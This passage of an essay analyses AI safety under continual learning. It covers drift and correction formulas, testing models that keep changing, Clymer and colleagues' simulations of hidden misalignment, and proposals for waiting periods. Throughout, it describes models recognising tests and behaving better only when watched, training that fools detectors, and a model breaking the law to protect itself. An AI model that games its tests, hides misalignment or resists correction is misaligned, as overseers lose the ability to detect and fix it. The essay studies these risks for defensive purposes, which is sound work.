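If half the work is measurable and agents do it ten times as fast, alignment research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. It can never reach twice its original speed, however fast the agents do the measurable half. The same formula applies to capability research, but more of that work probably has a clear score, such as pretraining loss or the share of programs that run correctly. If 90% of it went ten times as fast, the whole would go about 5.3 times as fast. But a clear score is not enough by itself, since agents in the Epoch AI test had one and still did not match the human discovery.

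More alignment work can become measurable. In a study that compared alignment and capability tests, AI agents explored the tests for the researchers, and the results show which details tend to reveal that a model is being tested. Developers can make those details more realistic, then count how often models still recognise the test.

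## How quickly developers can correct a changing system

In the AI version of the argument, developers take the place of natural selection, so the size of the speed gap depends on how fast a system changes and on how often and how well developers correct it.

### Drift and correction

The formula for a population that follows a moving optimum also describes a system under repeated correction. Suppose the system drifts by an amount d between corrections, and each correction removes a fraction c of its deviation from what developers intend. Taking each deviation just before a correction,

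next deviation = (1 − c) × last deviation + d

Like the lag in the earlier model, the deviation settles at a constant size:

d / c

For example, the number of harmful requests a system agrees to, out of every hundred, might rise by 1 between corrections. If each correction removes half of the excess, the excess is 1 before the first correction, 1.5 before the second and 1.75 before the third, and it settles at 2. In the earlier worked example, selection closed 0.0148 of the gap per generation. If each correction removed only that fraction of the excess, the excess would settle at about 68.

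Correcting the system more often makes d smaller if each correction removes the same fraction of the deviation. If the system drifts by 1 a month, corrections that each remove half of the deviation would hold d to about 0.07 if made daily and to 2 if made monthly. But daily corrections that each removed less than 1.7% of the deviation would leave d larger than those monthly corrections would.

The formula assumes steady drift, but real systems can change in jumps, as the customer service agent did when it learned to give refunds. For sudden changes, the correction interval matters mainly because it limits how long the harm can continue.

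Developers can correct only the deviations they detect. For an undetected deviation, c is zero and it keeps growing, however frequent the checks are. Suppose the checks miss a tenth of the drift in the monthly example. The visible part settles at 1.8, while the hidden part grows by 0.1 a month, overtakes the visible part after 18 months and reaches 10 after 100 months. The hidden part would grow more slowly if the changes in it partly cancelled each other out.

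Developers can act much faster than natural selection, but usually only on problems they find, whereas natural selection doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

### Optimization slack

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes the gap more broadly as "optimization slack", or how far an inner learning process can go before an outer process corrects it. Evolution left brains an enormous amount of this slack.

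The idea of slack clarifies the earlier debate. Soares warns about what can happen in a system with a lot of slack, and Pope replies that AI training has far less than evolution had. In Byrnes's story, the slack exists because Ev is absent.

Nobody has a way to measure slack yet. One possible measure is the number of reasoning steps a model takes between rewarded actions. Researchers could also train one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then compare how well each behaves in new situations.

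The definition also combines the time between corrections with how much the corrector knows, which the drift formula separates. If developers test a system every minute but the tests are uninformative, the system has little slack in time but a lot in information. The essay also uses the term inconsistently. By its definition, culture increased slack, because people could build up knowledge without waiting for selection. But when the essay retells Pope's argument, it describes culture as reducing slack, apparently because less learning was wasted.

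A commenter doubts that slack is what divides the two sides. Pope's side would concede if AI training turned out to have a lot of slack, but evidence of little slack would not persuade Yudkowsky's side, because they also doubt that people can and will use their chances to intervene.

### What developers can do that selection cannot

Natural selection acts only after some individuals have left fewer offspring than others, while developers can prepare for a problem before it happens. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident prompted the delay.

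Developers can also look inside a model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while its engine rebuilds itself. If researchers knew which 50 internal features make a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every batch of updates without testing huge numbers of requests, and they might find damage before the model's behaviour changed.

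However, current methods describe a model at one moment, and researchers have no mature way to follow its features as it learns more. They would also have to check the right features. Guo and colleagues found damage to the link between recognising harmful requests and refusing them, which a check on recognition alone would have missed.

If developers restore an earlier version, they remove everything the system has learned since, including changes that nobody detected. This makes c equal to 1 even for hidden deviations. A company that reset its agents every month could limit hidden drift inside them to one month's worth. But each reset would delete a month of useful learning. It would not recover files the agents had destroyed or fix faults that the earlier version already had.

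Developers can forbid lasting updates to an AI system, whereas nobody could have stopped human culture from changing. But a coding assistant without lasting updates will repeat a mistake on the same project no matter how often its users correct it, so companies have a strong commercial reason to let their systems learn.

### Tests on a model that keeps changing

Developers normally finish training a model, fix its weights, test it and then release it. The tests remain informative after release because users get the same weights that the testers examined. Continual learning through weight updates changes those weights after release, so the earlier tests may no longer describe the model people are using.

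The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, which passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting those flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, most of them with good reason, so it learns to refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of test questions and answer them more carefully. By then the original test results no longer describe how CodeBot behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

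The AI researcher Stephanie Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that alignment training is too large and expensive a part of training for developers to keep repeating it. They do it before release, using reinforcement learning to give a model its intended behaviour. Chan says current safety tests are also too expensive to run continually.

How serious this is depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which learns about the business and updates every minute. That would produce 720,000 new versions a day. In another, half the world's adults each have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

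Cheaper tests would not completely solve the problem, because a model that learns from everything it does may also learn from being tested. It could then become better at passing the tests without becoming safer.

Agents that learn only by writing notes raise a milder version of the problem. Developers cannot easily imitate months of real memories in a test, and testing deployed agents at intervals would take a lot of resources. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* is cautiously optimistic that ordinary pre-release tests will be enough if the notes are readable and have only a limited effect on the agent.

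The essay also points out that removing dangerous information from training data protects people less if a system can learn that information while in use.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argues that AI companies' safety reports generally use tests before release to judge a model's motives, then assume that those motives will last. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model did discuss whether misalignment could spread during deployment, but its overall risk assessment did not refer to that discussion. Mallen wants such assessments to cover how stable a model's motives are throughout deployment.

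Some tests may suit changing systems better. Chan suggests checking relationships that should hold whatever the system has learned. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day as by night, even after the laws change. Chan notes that nobody had yet applied these checks to continual learning, and doubts that they would be enough. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* cites Pacchiardi and colleagues, who propose testing how a system's behaviour develops with experience rather than testing a frozen copy.

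Most of these problems have yet to arise. According to the Oxford analysis, the leading models did not have large-scale continual learning in January 2026, and it was fairly far off by the standards of AI.

### Whether misalignment builds up under imperfect tests

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal's *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025) examines the more pessimistic hypothesis that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications if developers keep using the same imperfect tests to select for alignment.

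In this argument, alignment is like the heat in a warm pot. Heat concentrated in a pot is an unusual arrangement, so random motion spreads it out. Alignment is also a very particular state, so random changes to a system's weights or memory should tend to make the system less aligned. Developers can remove the misaligned agents they find, but the ones they miss remain.

Suppose 1% of aligned agents become misaligned in each round, and tests can never detect 5% of these cases. If developers replace all the other misaligned agents with aligned ones, about 5% of the population will have undetected misalignment after 100 rounds, and about 39% after 1,000.

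But the comparison with heat proves less than it seems to. To survive the tests, an agent has to be misaligned and also hide it well, which is a very particular state too. The hypothesis therefore needs three further claims:

- Far more possible versions of a model are secretly misaligned than aligned.
- Training can move a model from one kind to the other without making it perform worse along the way.
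- After a great deal of training, a model tends to end up as whichever kind is more numerous.

Clymer and colleagues knew of no experiments that had tested these claims.

They also simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how easily they became misaligned and whether tests could detect it. Alignment declined surprisingly slowly because the agents that drifted fastest usually dropped out first, and after many rounds most of those left were slow to drift. When fewer agents were stable at the start, however, much more hidden misalignment built up before the decline slowed.

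A second simulation suggests that corrections can become less effective with use. When a detector reports misalignment, training can improve the score by making the model better aligned or by making the detector less likely to report a problem. In the simulation, training did some of both, so the detector became less reliable with each correction, and c in the drift formula fell. The model stayed aligned if fooling the detector also made the model sufficiently worse at its work.

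The evidence from real models is mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its written reasoning seemed mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues also trained two models on neutral examples of following instructions, then tested whether they would break the law to protect themselves. Llama 3 70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned, then less. The researchers could not explain the difference.

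They guess that the hypothesis is false, or that the process it describes is too slow to matter because developers can improve their tests in the meantime. They are less sure about future systems, which may hide misalignment better and change faster.

One commenter expects random damage to a language model's later training to make it behave more like the raw text predictor it started as. Such damage could cause incoherent bad behaviour, but probably not a new goal. If a model became misaligned because it learned to complete tasks by any means, the commenter would blame what developers rewarded rather than random drift.

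### Comparing the remedies

Proposed remedies work on different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on total drift | How far a system can move from the version that developers tested | A small measured change can have a large effect |
| Readable memory | How much of the drift people can find and remove | Some kinds of learning may need weight updates |
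| Repeated evaluation | How soon developers find a problem | It is expensive, and the system may learn to pass the tests |
| Regular retraining of character | How much deviation remains after each correction | It may miss hidden problems or teach the system to hide them |
| Slower release | How long developers have before a change affects others | It helps only if they use the time to find and fix problems |

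A limit on total drift could work automatically. The Oxford analysis suggests retesting a system whenever it moves a set distance from the version testers examined. Choosing what to measure is difficult, since 100 harmless examples were enough to make one small model answer most harmful requests. Competition could also weaken the limits. If developers of open models released much more capable agents that could change without limit, other companies might feel pressure to follow.

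Developers might instead protect the most important parts of a system and let the rest change. Chan compares this to the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of human belief, in which people give up everyday beliefs easily but hold on to logic and fundamental values. But in current models, safety training and other abilities share the same weights. Some studies suggest that further training mostly adds a shallow layer over what a model already does, but safety training may itself be part of that layer. In one case Chan mentions, someone turned one of OpenAI's open models back into something like a raw text predictor by training it on a small collection of web pages.

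Storing an agent's memory as text helps make it readable, but *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* points out that people also need to know how the agent chooses which notes to use and whether it mentions them in its reasoning. Otherwise they could read every note without learning which one led to an action.

The same essay describes a way for an agent to learn from rewards without changing its weights. A second model reads a set of answers with their scores and proposes better instructions for the agent, written in text that people can read. This method doesn't yet work as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, so developers might use it only for the lessons that matter most for safety. If developers start with readable memory, it may also last, because companies would build other software around it and find it costly to switch.

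*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing only a small amount of character retraining each day, which could take fairly little compute. This might undo the ordinary effects of a job on an agent, such as a growing habit of flattering customers. It would be less reliable against an agent that had learned to behave well only during retraining.

Companies could also keep their most changeable agents for internal use and release tested snapshots of them, each replacing the last. Customers would then get a fixed version, but the internal agents would keep changing and might be helping to build the next model.

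### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines possible legislation, including a limit on how quickly AI can help to improve AI. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it.

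A wait like this would give people time to examine each model before it influenced the next, but it would not make their tests better at finding hidden problems.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could get longer. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days completely inadequate. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days.

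Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, is more positive about waiting periods but also wants longer ones. *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives estimates from the group's model, all of them very uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
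| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. By contrast, Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The estimate excludes any benefit from the safety work done during those six weeks.

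Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so Lifland favours pausing AI research and negotiating an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objects to the whole plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he calls it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the large companies they are supposed to control. A large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of complying, but Sacks argues that this would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Safety advocates answer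 that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

The waiting period would apply only to significantly more capable models at the frontier, so most small custom models should be exempt. Sacks's objection is stronger against compulsory assessments and audits, if the law defined the frontier broadly. Continual learning would also strengthen it. In Chan's scenario of 500 companies with constantly changing models, even a modest requirement for each new version would be unworkable.

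A waiting period also needs a starting date. The date is easy to set when a company finishes training one model and then begins another, but an agent that learns every day may never have a clear point at which it becomes a new model. Lawmakers would have to decide how much change restarts the wait, which raises the same measurement problem as a limit on drift.
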